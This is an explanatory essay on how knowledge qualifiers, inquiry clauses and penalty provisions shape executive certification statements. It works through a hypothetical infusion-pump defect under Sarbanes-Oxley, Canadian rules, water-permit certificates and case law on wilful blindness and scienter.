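# Knowledge qualifiers and the wording of executive certification statements

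## What a certification statement commits its signatory to

A certificate is a signed statement that something is true, which a named person makes because a law, a regulator or a company policy requires it. Chief executives of companies listed in the United States certify their financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in a statement that includes the words "based on my knowledge". In the European Union, a named professional called the Qualified Person certifies each batch of a medicine before release, without any such qualifier. Makers of medical devices also sign declarations, and lawmakers have begun to ask for statements from the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

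The wording of a certification statement affects what would make it false. Some signatories state without qualification that something is true. Others add a knowledge qualifier, such as "to my knowledge", which limits the statement to what they know. An inquiry clause, such as "after reasonable inquiry", adds that the signatory looked into the matter before signing. Other signatories claim only "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence.

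### One defect and four states of knowledge

In an invented case, a company makes an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In a bench test, the pump runs at twice the set rate after a battery change. The engineer writes up the result and saves it in his own project folder, where it stays. Three weeks later, the head of the division signs a certificate stating, "This pump has no serious safety defect," and the company ships the pump.

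The certificate is wrong whatever the executive had in mind. She could, though, have been in any of four positions when she signed:

1. She knew. The engineer had told her about the battery test.
2. She suspected it and avoided asking. She had heard that the battery tests went badly, and she told her staff to keep the results out of her briefings until after the launch.
3. She would have found it by reasonable inquiry. She suspected nothing, but she never asked the test team whether any result was still open, and the question would have brought out the file.
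4. She could not have found it that way. She asked the team, read the test summaries and followed up the gaps, but the engineer had filed the result under another product and told nobody.

Actual knowledge is what a person in fact knows, and only the executive who had heard about the test from the engineer clearly has it. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. Statutes and courts often signal it with the phrase "knew or should have known", and it covers the executive who never asked her test team. The wording of the pump certificate does not specify how far a reasonable inquiry must go. A reasonable executive might only have to ask the head of testing, or she might have to order a search of the project folders.

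### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate can be described by its signatory, object, qualifier and penalty provision. The signatory is the natural person who signs. The object is what that person vouches for, which may be a document, a product, a system of controls or the signatory's own acts. The qualifier is whatever limits the claim, and many certificates have none. The penalty provision sets the consequences of a false certificate and is usually in a statute rather than in the certificate itself.

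In the pump case, the object of the certification is the product, and there is no qualifier. Changing the object can matter as much as changing the qualifier. If the executive had certified that the file of test results was complete, her statement would have been false even if the pump was good and the engineer's result was a faulty reading. If she had certified only that she had read the test summaries, her statement might have been true in all four positions. The example so far has no penalty provision, so nobody can say what the executive stands to lose.

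### When the statement is false

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court considered how much difference a qualifier makes. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had filed a registration statement, the document a US company must file before it sells securities to the public. In it, Omnicare said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the stock also sued, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which does not require a buyer to prove intent to deceive.

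The justices imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper set a month earlier, her statement is false, even if she has not heard of the new set. If she instead says "I believe" that her televisions have the highest resolution, the statement is true on the same facts, because it reports a view she holds. It would be false if she knew that the competitor's set was sharper.

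However, "I believe" protects a signatory less than it appears to. The Supreme Court (2015) also held that a reasonable investor may infer from a statement of opinion something about how the speaker formed it. A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, may mislead investors by omitting that fact, even if the belief is sincere. Omitting one junior lawyer's doubts would not mislead them if six senior colleagues had approved the conduct, because investors do not expect every known fact to support the opinion. Justice Scalia agreed with the outcome but thought this went too far. In his view, a listener who relies on an expert's opinion assumes only that the expert made whatever investigation the expert thought adequate. The holding concerns section 11's ban on misleading omissions, so it does not automatically apply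 to every certificate. But it suggests that qualifying a certification with words about the signatory's state of mind may not remove all question of what she did before signing.

A knowledge qualifier also leaves more room for a signatory who suspects a defect than a statement of belief does. If the executive who told her staff to hold back the results thinks the pump is probably defective, she cannot truthfully sign "I believe this pump has no serious safety defect", because she does not believe it. But "To my knowledge, this pump has no serious safety defect" most naturally means that she knows of no such defect, and taken literally, that may be true.

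### When a false statement is punishable

A false certificate alone may not make its signatory liable. The penalty provision also contains a fault standard, the state of mind that a prosecutor or claimant has to prove. American speech law similarly separates what a statement says from the speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, the Supreme Court majority held that whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, while the sender's state of mind bears on whether the state may punish him. The opinion drew on defamation law, under which a public figure cannot recover for a false statement about them unless the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

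A legislature can follow the same pattern in a certificate by requiring an unqualified statement but penalising only knowing falsehood. The pump executive whose diligent questions turned up nothing has then signed a false certificate but committed no offence. A legislature can also do the reverse and impose strict liability for a false statement that begins "to my knowledge". That statement is false only if she knew of the defect, so her knowledge must still be proved. The two designs therefore punish the signatory in nearly the same circumstances. They differ for everyone else, because under the unqualified wording the defect makes the certificate false, and a duty to correct it or withdraw the product can then apply without any finding about what she knew.

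*Counterman* also sets out the usual levels of fault. A person acts with purpose, or intent, when she consciously desires the result, which for a certificate means she wants readers to believe something untrue. She acts with knowledge when she is practically certain of the result, which here means she is aware the statement is false. Recklessness is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence is failing to see a risk that she should have seen. Under strict liability, the signatory's state of mind is irrelevant. Section 11 comes close to this, since an issuer of securities can be liable even for an innocent misstatement.

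Negligence and constructive knowledge overlap substantially, and people often treat them as the same. A court that finds negligence blames the signatory for not having found the fact, while one that applies constructive knowledge treats her as having known it, which can bring her under a rule that requires knowledge.

The *Counterman* majority chose recklessness as the minimum mental state for threats, partly because direct evidence of what someone thought is rare and more demanding standards are harder for the state to prove. A more demanding standard would also have let off people who consciously accepted a substantial risk of serious harm. Both considerations apply to certificates. The Court required a mental state at all because it feared deterring lawful speech, but that reason has much less force when the law compels the statement.

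Proof of a worse state of mind generally satisfies a lower standard too. For example, the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes, provides that where recklessness is enough, knowledge is also enough. For the pump example, the last column of the table therefore gives the worst state of mind that the executive's conduct shows if she signed the unqualified statement.

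| The executive's position | "This pump has no serious safety defect" | "To my knowledge, this pump has no serious safety defect" | Highest fault standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the defect | False | False | Knowledge, or intent if she meant to mislead |
| Suspected it and avoided asking | False | True on the bare words; false if a court counts wilful blindness as knowledge | Knowledge if she was wilfully blind; otherwise usually recklessness |
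| Would have found it by reasonable inquiry | False | True, unless the law reads in constructive knowledge | Negligence |
| Could not have found it that way | False | True | None; only strict liability applies |

### Wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court may treat an executive who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as if she knew it. Without this doctrine, a knowledge standard would seem to reward her for not asking. The leading American statement of the test is the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces.

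Pentalpha, an appliance maker in Hong Kong, had agreed to supply fryers to the American company Sunbeam. It bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patent. It did not tell him about the copying. He missed SEB's American patent and wrote a letter saying the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe, and the Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued Sunbeam.

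The appeals court had found against Pentalpha because the company "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB held a patent. The Supreme Court thought this standard too loose. It required a wilfully blind defendant to "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists" and to "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". A defendant who is merely aware of a risk and indifferent to it meets neither requirement. The majority ranked wilful blindness above recklessness, where the defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and ranked negligence, where the defendant should have known of such a risk, lowest.

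Pentalpha still lost. Its chief executive, John Sham, held US patents himself and knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings, yet the company had copied a fryer bought in Hong Kong. The strongest evidence against him was that he hid the copying from his own lawyer. The Court could see no motive for this except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. This is probably the most useful part of the case for anyone who signs certificates, because Sham did commission an inquiry but withheld the one fact it needed to be worthwhile.

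In the pump example, the instruction to keep test results out of the briefings looks like a deliberate action. Whether the executive believed there was a high probability of a defect depends on what she had heard, and a vague rumour of battery trouble would more likely make her reckless. A signatory who strongly suspects a problem but never asks about it is harder to classify. The majority faulted the appeals court for not requiring active efforts to avoid knowledge, but one of the decisions it cited as agreeing with its own test treats an intentional failure to investigate as enough when the facts had put the defendant on notice.

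Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. He pointed out that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as culpable as those who know, citing a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether his client is lying on the stand. But he did not think his reading would let many people escape liability, because evidence that someone avoided the truth is often evidence that he already knew it. He thought a jury could perhaps have found actual knowledge on Pentalpha's facts.

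Other formulations do not require avoidance. Under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. That exception addresses Kennedy's point about the person who weighs the odds and concludes that the fact does not exist. New Jersey has enacted similar language. Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) lists awareness of a high probability as one way of acting "knowingly" with respect to surrounding circumstances. Under rules like these, an executive who was almost certain of the defect, and did not believe the pump was sound, would have known of it even if she had never told anyone to keep quiet.

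In *Global-Tech*, the Court was interpreting a statutory knowledge requirement, so its test bears directly on the fault standard. The Court did not decide what "to my knowledge" means when a signatory writes the words herself. A court might well read the phrase the same way, but defining knowledge in the certificate to include wilful blindness is a safer way to get that result.

### Why "reasonable assurance" is a different kind of limit

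"To my knowledge" and "reasonable assurance" both make a statement easier to sign, but they limit different things. A signatory who writes "to my knowledge" allows that there may be relevant facts she doesn't know. If she writes that a testing system gives "reasonable assurance" that serious defects will come to light, she is claiming that the system works well, while allowing that it may still miss something.

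The first statement can be true of a dangerous pump if the executive knows of no defect. The second can also be true of a dangerous pump, if a sound system missed one result. It can also be false when every pump is safe, if the company hardly tested them and was lucky.

Suppose the executive who made every reasonable inquiry had signed both statements. "To my knowledge, this pump has no serious safety defect" would be true. The statement about the testing system would be easier to challenge, because one engineer could file a dangerous result under the wrong product and nobody would notice. A single lapse does not prove that the system fell short of reasonable assurance, but the dispute would be over whether it had, and her honesty would not be a defense. A claimant would need evidence about how test results reach the people who decide on release, such as how often results go astray and who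 checks.

A signatory can also use both limits in one sentence: "To my knowledge, our testing system gives reasonable assurance that serious defects will come to light." To show that this is false, a claimant must prove that the system fell short of a standard that allows for some failures, and that the executive knew this.

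## Sarbanes-Oxley certificates and the words "based on my knowledge"

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Two of its provisions require chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' periodic reports. Section 302 requires a certificate in which two statements begin "based on my knowledge" and the rest have no such qualifier. Section 906 requires an unqualified statement, but an officer who signs it commits a crime only if she knows that the report does not meet the section's requirements.

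Suppose the infusion-pump maker's shares trade in New York. Its annual report tells investors that the new pump passed all its safety tests, which is untrue because it did not pass the engineer's battery test. The pump is the company's main product, so the error is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The chief executive must sign both certificates. Like the division head, she could be in any of the four states of knowledge when she signs.

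### The statements in the section 302 certificate

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had 30 days from enactment to write the rules. The table summarizes the certificate as the SEC first adopted it in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). The SEC has since revised the statements about controls, but the knowledge qualifier still appears in the same two places.

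| What the officer states | Knowledge qualifier |
|---|---|
| She has reviewed the report | None |
| The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission of one | "Based on my knowledge" |
| The financial information fairly presents the company's condition, results and cash flows in all material respects | "Based on my knowledge" |
| She and the other certifying officers are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, designed them to bring material information to the officers, evaluated them within 90 days before filing, and reported their conclusions | None |
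| They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in internal controls, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls | None |
| The report indicates whether internal controls changed significantly after the evaluation | None |

When an officer certifies that she has reviewed the report, she is describing her own conduct, so the statement is true if she read the report, even if the report is wrong. For foreign companies' annual reports, the SEC estimated that certification would add five hours per company for reading the report and thinking critically about it.

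In the two statements about the report's contents, the pump executive vouches for accuracy only as far as her knowledge goes. Section 302, as it appears in the Federal Register (2002), uses the phrase "based on the officer's knowledge", which the certificate changes to "based on my knowledge". Because the error concerns a safety test, the statement most at risk in her case is the one about untrue statements.

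The fair-presentation statement covers more than compliance with accounting rules. The SEC believed Congress wanted officers to vouch for the financial information as a whole, including the choice of accounting policies and any extra disclosure investors need for an accurate picture. An officer therefore can't defend misleading accounts just by showing that every entry followed generally accepted accounting principles, but she can still say she did not know the accounts were misleading.

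### Where the duty to investigate comes from

Taken alone, the two qualified statements would favour an executive who learned very little. The SEC said the qualifier was not meant to change officers' existing obligations, but the certificate's own duty to find things out comes from the unqualified statements about controls.

"Disclosure controls and procedures" are a company's means of collecting the information it must disclose and reporting it on time. They include procedures for passing information to senior managers early enough for them to decide what to publish. The SEC defined the term broadly because it thought Congress wanted officers to certify that reports also included material non-financial information, such as a dangerous result in a pump test. The Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) quotes the statutory version of the duty, under which officers certify that they designed controls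 to ensure that people within the company and its consolidated subsidiaries make material information known to the officers.

This limits how much the executive can benefit from not knowing something. If she says she did not know about the battery test, she has to explain why the system she certified failed to bring it to her attention.

The SEC's transition rules are good evidence that it read the control statements as requiring action. Officers had to certify the contents of any report filed after the rules took effect on 29 August 2002. But the control statements applied only to reports on periods ending on or after that date, because officers had to take steps such as evaluating the controls before they could sign.

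At the pump company, an executive who told her staff to keep test results out of her briefings could not truthfully certify that she had designed controls to bring her material information. The case is less certain for an executive who suspected nothing and never asked. If no procedure carried safety results from the test laboratory to the people drafting the annual report, her statement about the design of the controls is probably false, even if she made it in good faith. If nobody evaluated the controls before she signed, her statement that she evaluated them is also false.

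The duty has limits, though. The SEC let each company develop an evaluation procedure that suited its business, but recommended a committee to consider which information is material and report to senior management. The executive certifies that channels of information exist and that she has checked them, but she does not have to call the test laboratory herself. She also makes no general claim to have investigated, unlike officers in Canada, whose accuracy statement includes the words "having exercised reasonable diligence".

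"Ensure" describes what the officers designed the controls to do. The SEC elsewhere described the company's underlying duty as maintaining controls that give reasonable assurance, so one misfiled result would not normally make the statement false.

The statement about deficiencies and fraud is harder to interpret. It covers fraud "whether or not material", and read literally, it would be false if the finance department employed a fraudster whom nobody had caught. But a court would probably limit the statement to what the officer and her colleagues had discovered, since she can hardly disclose what nobody has found.

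### The June 2002 order and the ban on changing the words

An officer may not change the wording of the section 302 certificate, even if the change looks inconsequential. The SEC had imposed a similar ban on 27 June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, when it ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to file sworn statements about their recent reports. The companies generally had annual revenues above $1.2 billion, according to Perkins Coie's *Practical Recommendations for Section 906 Certification* (2002).

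Kirkland & Ellis (2002) explained to clients that officers had to swear to the best of their knowledge and based on their review of the company's latest annual report and later filings, such as quarterly reports and proxy materials. An officer could either sign the SEC's wording or swear a statement describing the facts that would make that wording incorrect. Either way, she had to declare whether she had reviewed the contents of her statement with the audit committee.

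In the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002), the staff treated any change to the wording as a choice of the second option, so an officer who altered the form had to explain what would make the original statement incorrect. A cover letter that qualified the statement had the same effect. The staff planned to sort the statements on the SEC's website into those that followed the exact form and "all others".

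Some officers had made small edits, such as changing "reports" to the singular because their company had filed only one. The staff asked them to stop because even a harmless change could slow down processing, and because an officer might alter the substance by accident, for example by leaving out a report when listing the covered reports by name.

The staff were explaining the order, not section 302, but their concern about unintended changes of substance applies to both. Inserting the three words "to my knowledge" before the statement about designing controls would weaken the part of the certificate that does most to prevent uninformed signing. A fixed form also lets investors notice when an officer refuses to sign it, without comparing hundreds of slightly different texts.

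Very few officers refused to certify their companies' reports. *SEC staff completes processing of CEO, CFO statements* gives a count of 16 companies whose officers instead filed explanations or other forms of certification. Harvey Pitt, then chairman of the SEC, said the procedure had had the desired effect.

The count is weak evidence of whether the reports were accurate, because officers swore only to the best of their knowledge. When a company had replaced its chief executive, the SEC staff required the new one to sign based on his or her own knowledge. Someone three weeks into the job could have sworn honestly to a predecessor's reports while knowing very little about the facts behind them.

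Board Options' *CEO and CFO Certification of Securities Filings*, a guide to the order, raised the question "Am I better off if I know nothing?" Under the literal wording of the oath, an officer who knew less did face less risk, provided that she reviewed the reports and was not wilfully blind. Two months later, Section 302 made staying ignorant much less attractive by requiring her to certify the controls too.

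### Section 906 and the missing qualifier

Section 906, now 18 U.S.C. 1350, requires a separate written statement from the chief executive and chief financial officer with every periodic report that contains financial statements. They certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and that its information fairly presents the company's financial condition and results in all material respects. Neither claim has a knowledge qualifier. The claim of full compliance also has no materiality limit, so an omission too small to interest investors could make it untrue.

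The penalty provision supplies the knowledge requirement instead. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* reproduces the two tiers:

| What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| The officer certified, knowing that the report did not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| The officer wilfully certified, knowing that the report did not meet the requirements | $5 million | 20 years |

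A court can impose a fine, imprisonment or both. Since both tiers require knowledge, wilfulness must mean something more than knowledge. American courts often take it to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though the meaning varies between statutes.

If the pump executive knew of the battery test when she signed, her signature would help the prosecution. The Business Crimes Bulletin pointed out that individual criminal liability depends on personal knowledge and participation. Section 906 requires a chief executive to take part in disclosure she might otherwise have left to others.

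Congress may not have intended the two certificates to differ in this way. A committee of the American Bar Association (2003) traced their history in a letter to the SEC. In March 2002, President Bush proposed that chief executives attest to disclosure of the information "of which the CEO is aware". The Senate's version of section 302 was simpler and required executives to certify only that the financial statements and disclosures were appropriate and that the statements presented the company fairly. Senators Biden and Hatch then added section 906 on the Senate floor, which used nearly the same wording and carried criminal penalties.

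When the two houses reconciled their bills, negotiators replaced the Senate's section 302 with six more detailed elements, apparently taken word for word from an earlier bill by Representative LaFalce. They did not make the same changes to section 906, and no committee report explains why. Hurried drafting may therefore explain why section 906 lacks a knowledge qualifier, although the omission fits well with a penalty that already requires knowledge.

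Lawyers disagreed about whether the absence of a knowledge qualifier mattered. Simpson Thacher (2002) gave clients a form of the certificate under a heading that included the words "No Knowledge Qualifier". Faegre Drinker's *CEOs and CFOs Required to Certify SEC Reports* also noted that the certificate had no qualifier, but added that penalties applied only to an officer who knowingly submitted a false certificate. Some officers add "to my knowledge" anyway.

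The strongest case for adding a knowledge qualifier came from the American Bar Association committee, which was not speaking for the whole association. Some companies were publishing their section 906 certificates while others sent them to the SEC confidentially, and in March 2003 the SEC proposed making publication compulsory. The committee said that lawyers had become reasonably comfortable with the unqualified wording because a prosecutor would have to prove knowledge anyway. But investors suing over a published certificate might not have to prove it, and the committee feared that the signature could then work as a warranty, making the signatory answerable for an error she knew nothing about. If publication became compulsory, the committee wanted the SEC to let officers add a knowledge qualifier and limit "fully complies" to material respects.

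Perkins Coie was less worried and generally recommended publishing the certificate. It reasoned that any additional civil risk was probably small, because investors who sued over the certificate would most likely sue over the report as well.

Adding "to my knowledge" changes little for a prosecutor, who must prove knowledge with or without the words. It matters more to other people, who could no longer show that the certificate was false from the battery test alone. According to the committee, the SEC had declined to settle the wording because it regarded section 906 as a criminal statute for the Department of Justice. The committee accepted that an officer who qualified the certificate in a material respect would have to disclose why.

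Although the penalty depends on knowledge, Perkins Coie advised officers to carry out reasonable diligence before signing. It suggested interviewing the people who had prepared the report, meeting the auditors separately, keeping a record of the process and using "subcertifications", in which lower-level managers certify the information in their own areas. In the pump company, the head of testing might have to certify that no safety result was still open. If he or she answered honestly, the chief executive would either learn of the battery test, and so be unable to sign, or have evidence that she had asked and been told of no open results. The method fails if the head of testing signs without asking the engineers.

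### How courts read the signature

Investors who sue over a false report usually rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They must prove scienter, a guilty state of mind, which includes severe recklessness in the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act also requires them to set out facts at the start that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter. Many investors have no access to internal documents at that stage, so a signed certificate is attractive evidence.

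The Eleventh Circuit's *Garfield v. NDC Health Corporation* (2006) concerned a healthcare company accused of channel stuffing, or using discounts and other incentives to push excess stock onto distributors so that current sales look better. A pension fund alleged that the company's officers had discussed the practice at monthly meetings and decided that the company needed to "make its numbers". The fund argued that the officers' Sarbanes-Oxley certificates were further evidence of scienter, because they had certified that they had reviewed the reports, that the reports were accurate and that they had designed controls to bring them material information.

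The court refused to infer scienter from the signature. It reasoned that if a false certificate were enough, investors could establish scienter whenever a listed company made an accounting error, and the stricter pleading rules would be pointless. It held that a certificate is evidence of scienter only if the officer was severely reckless in signing it. An officer is severely reckless if, because of glaring accounting irregularities or other "red flags", she had reason to know or should have suspected that the financial statements were materially wrong.

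The court defined severe recklessness more narrowly than negligence, although "should have suspected" sounds like negligence. Severe recklessness requires an extreme departure from ordinary care, and a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or must have noticed because it was so obvious. This is still easier to prove than wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*, because investors do not have to show that the officer took deliberate steps to avoid the truth.

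The facts in *Garfield* suggest that the threshold is high. Money owed to one division grew from $200,000 to almost $11 million in about 18 months. In one quarter, the company increased its allowance for customers who might not pay by $4.26 million, nearly seven times the average for the previous three quarters. The court called the figures "somewhat alarming" but did not think they showed that the accounts were untrue, and it upheld the dismissal of the case. The company had by then announced that it would restate several years of results, but the court did not consider this because the fund had not included it in its complaint.

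The court's reasoning has a gap. The pension fund was describing statements from the section 302 certificate, including the one about controls, but the court based its analysis of Sarbanes-Oxley on section 906, where it found no mention of civil liability or pleading scienter. It did not separately consider what follows if an officer certifies that she designed and evaluated controls when she did neither. An officer knows whether she has evaluated the controls, so a false claim to have done so seems to be much better evidence of her state of mind than an accounting error she might have missed.

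The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi took the same approach in 2007, refusing to infer scienter from the certificate alone and looking for red flags (Hamilton, 2007). Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) describes both courts as rejecting the argument that the certificate alone was enough. Investors can still rely on it alongside other evidence, such as an email warning the officer about the accounts.

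When the SEC adopted the section 302 rules, it said that an officer who signed a false certificate could face SEC action for breaching the Exchange Act's reporting provisions, and both SEC and private action for securities fraud. It also said that certification created a new legal obligation without changing the standard of liability. Neither statement settles whether an officer who signs a false certificate in good faith breaches Rule 13a-14, which requires the certificate.

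In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states declined to decide whether a breach of Rule 13a-14 requires a particular state of mind (Posner, 2016). One judge agreed with the outcome but wrote separately because he thought the question was central. In his view, an inaccurate certificate is not necessarily a "false" one, and the SEC should have to show some "mental culpability".

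The wording of the certificate supports him on the two statements about the report's contents. An officer who says "based on my knowledge" and knows of no error has arguably said nothing false, so the rule needs no further state-of-mind requirement to protect her. His view would matter more for the unqualified statements. If an officer honestly but wrongly believes that her staff completed the evaluation of controls, her certificate is inaccurate, and the SEC's case might depend on whether it has to prove fault.

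The panel was stricter about pay. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes chief executives and chief financial officers return certain bonuses and share profits when misconduct leads their company to restate its accounts. The majority held that this applies whether the misconduct was the officer's own or the company's. An executive who knew nothing of the wrongdoing may therefore have to return pay even if everything she certified was true to her knowledge.

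### Which states of knowledge each certificate catches

The table applies the three certificates to the chief executive of the pump company. The June 2002 oath and the accuracy statement in section 302 share a column because both depend on her knowledge.

| The executive's position | June 2002 oath; section 302 statement on accuracy | Section 302 statements on controls | Section 906 certificate |
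|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the battery test | False | May be true, because the information reached her | False, and a crime |
| Suspected trouble and avoided asking | True on the bare words; false if wilful blindness counts as knowledge | False if she blocked the information | False; a crime if wilful blindness counts as knowledge |
| Would have found it by reasonable inquiry | True, unless the law reads in constructive knowledge | False if no procedure brought test results to her, or if nobody evaluated the controls | False, but no crime |
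| Could not have found it that way | True | Probably true, since one lapse does not prove a bad design | False, but no crime |

Each kind of statement in section 302 covers a case the other can miss. An executive who knew about the test may have had excellent controls, but she cannot truthfully say that she knew of no error. If she arranged not to know, she may be able to defend the accuracy statement on its literal wording, but she cannot defend the statement about controls.

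The executive who would have found the result by asking is the hardest to hold liable. She may have signed a false statement about controls, but investors would need to prove severe recklessness, and an unread result in an engineer's folder is not much of a red flag. The SEC may have an easier case, depending on how courts answer the question left open in *Jensen*. Prosecutors would have no case under section 906, because she did not know the report was wrong.

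Section 906 also does not cover an executive who was reckless but not wilfully blind, such as one who had heard only a vague rumour of battery trouble and signed without following it up. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a law-review comment, argues for extending criminal liability to recklessness. That change would cover her without changing the wording of the certificate she signs.

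## Certificates that say an inquiry was made

An inquiry clause requires an executive to state also that she looked into the matter before signing. It deals more directly than Sarbanes-Oxley does with executives who suspect nothing and never ask, because the added statement is about their own conduct and they usually know whether it is true.

### The four words Canada added

The Canadian Securities Administrators (2004), the umbrella body for Canada's provincial and territorial securities regulators, described their certification rule as a close parallel to the SEC's rules under section 302. Their *Summary of Comments and CSA Responses* explains that the two countries' markets were too integrated for very different rules, and that the certificate now "conforms substantially" to the American form.

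The inquiry clause came a few years later, in a shorter certificate for "venture issuers", mostly smaller companies whose shares trade outside the main exchanges. Many had too few staff to design and evaluate formal controls. From November 2007, regulators in most of the country let these companies' officers stop certifying controls, as the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Repeal and Replacement of Multilateral Instrument 52-109* records. A law-firm note, Mondaq's *Canadian Securities Administrators Propose Further Changes to Officer Certification Requirements*, noted that the phrase "having exercised reasonable diligence" was new and predicted that regulators would add it to the larger companies' certificates too.

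The two statements that begin "based on my knowledge" in the American certificate begin "based on my knowledge, having exercised reasonable diligence" in the Canadian one. The current Canadian forms, in the British Columbia Securities Commission's *National Instrument 52-109 Certification of Disclosure in Issuers' Annual and Interim Filings* (2008), use this wording in both the full and the short certificate. The statements about controls, which appear only in the full certificate, include neither "based on my knowledge" nor "having exercised reasonable diligence".

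The order of events suggests that the regulators wanted something to replace the statements about controls, which are the main source of the duty to inquire in the American certificate. Without a replacement, an officer of a venture issuer would have certified only that she had read the filings and knew of nothing wrong. A note below the signature on the short form states that officers are responsible for having processes that give them "sufficient knowledge" to support what they sign, but the note is addressed to readers and the officer does not certify it.

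Suppose the infusion-pump maker's shares trade in Toronto. Its chief executive reads the draft annual report, sees the claim that the new pump passed all its safety tests, and signs the certificate without asking anyone about it. She can truthfully say she knew of no error, but she will find it much harder to show that she exercised reasonable diligence, since the claim concerns the company's main product and one question to the test team would have exposed the error.

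It is less clear how much the four words changed Canadian law. Blakes (2004), a Canadian law firm, had already warned clients that an officer who signed the earlier certificate risked liability if she knew it was false, was reckless about its truth, or ought to have known it was false and had not exercised reasonable diligence in checking. On that view, the new wording mostly made an existing risk explicit to the person signing.

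Canadian regulators also generally accept US certificates in place of their own from a company that complies with the section 302 rules and the related American rules on internal controls, unless it has filed different financial statements in Canada. The company's officers then never claim to have exercised diligence. Regulators evidently did not think investors needed the diligence wording in every case, though they may still have considered it important, since the exemption saves cross-listed companies from duplicate paperwork.

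### Asking particular people

In the United States, a company that applies for a permit to discharge pollutants into water, or reports under one, must submit a certificate with a more specific inquiry clause. The wording is in eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, a section of the federal environmental regulations.

The signatory first states, without a knowledge qualifier, that staff prepared the document under her direction or supervision, following a system designed to ensure that qualified people gather and evaluate the information properly. She then states that the information is true, accurate and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief", based on her inquiry of the people who manage the system or those directly responsible for gathering the information. Finally, she acknowledges the significant penalties for false information, including possible fines and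 imprisonment for "knowing violations".

The inquiry clause in the water-permit certificate is easier to check than the Canadian one. An inspector who doubts the certificate can ask the people who ran the monitoring system whether the signatory spoke to them. Under the Canadian clause, an investor and an officer may agree about everything she did and still disagree about whether it amounted to reasonable diligence.

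The word "belief" also prevents a plant manager from truthfully signing if she thinks the figures are probably wrong.

However, the signatory can choose whom to ask. If the pump company used the same wording for its safety tests, the executive could question the head of testing, who manages the system, and not the engineers who gather the results. The head of testing might know nothing about a file in one engineer's project folder. The executive would still have made the inquiry she described, and her statement would be true. The form also does not specify what she has to ask, so a general question about whether everything was in order would satisfy it just as well as a request for every unresolved result.

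The regulations partly compensate by restricting who may sign. An inquiry by a junior compliance officer whom the plant staff could ignore would be worth much less than one by someone with authority over them. A company's permit application must be signed by a senior officer or by a facility manager with authority over major decisions. A manager who signs must also be able to ensure that the company sets up systems or takes other steps to gather complete and accurate information. Someone else can sign later reports, but only with written authorization sent to the regulator, and only if that person or post has overall responsibility for the facility or for the company's environmental matters.

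Another water-pollution certificate relies even more heavily on the answers the signatory receives. Under eCFR's *Monitoring*, a regulator may let certain dischargers submit a certificate instead of monitoring their wastewater for toxic organic chemicals. The signatory asks the people directly responsible for managing compliance with the limit on these chemicals, and certifies, to the best of her knowledge and belief, that nobody has dumped concentrated toxic organics into the wastewater since the last report. She also certifies, without that qualifier, that the facility is implementing the solvent management plan it gave the regulator.

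It makes sense that these two statements differ. A worker could pour solvent down a drain without telling anyone, whereas a company can find out whether it is following its own plan. But when a certificate replaces monitoring, there may be no measurement to show that a compliance manager gave the wrong answer.

### "After due inquiry" in contracts

Business contracts often include inquiry clauses, which mainly decide who pays for a problem discovered later. Suppose the owner of the pump company sells it before anyone opens the engineer's file, and promises in the sale agreement that "to the seller's knowledge, after due inquiry, no product has a serious safety defect".

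The buyer could read this promise as a claim that the owner made an inquiry and learned of no defect, or as the owner taking responsibility for anything that due inquiry would have revealed, whether or not anyone made one. Careful drafters avoid the ambiguity by defining "knowledge" as what certain named managers actually know and what they would know after due inquiry. The promise then covers constructive knowledge as well as actual knowledge.

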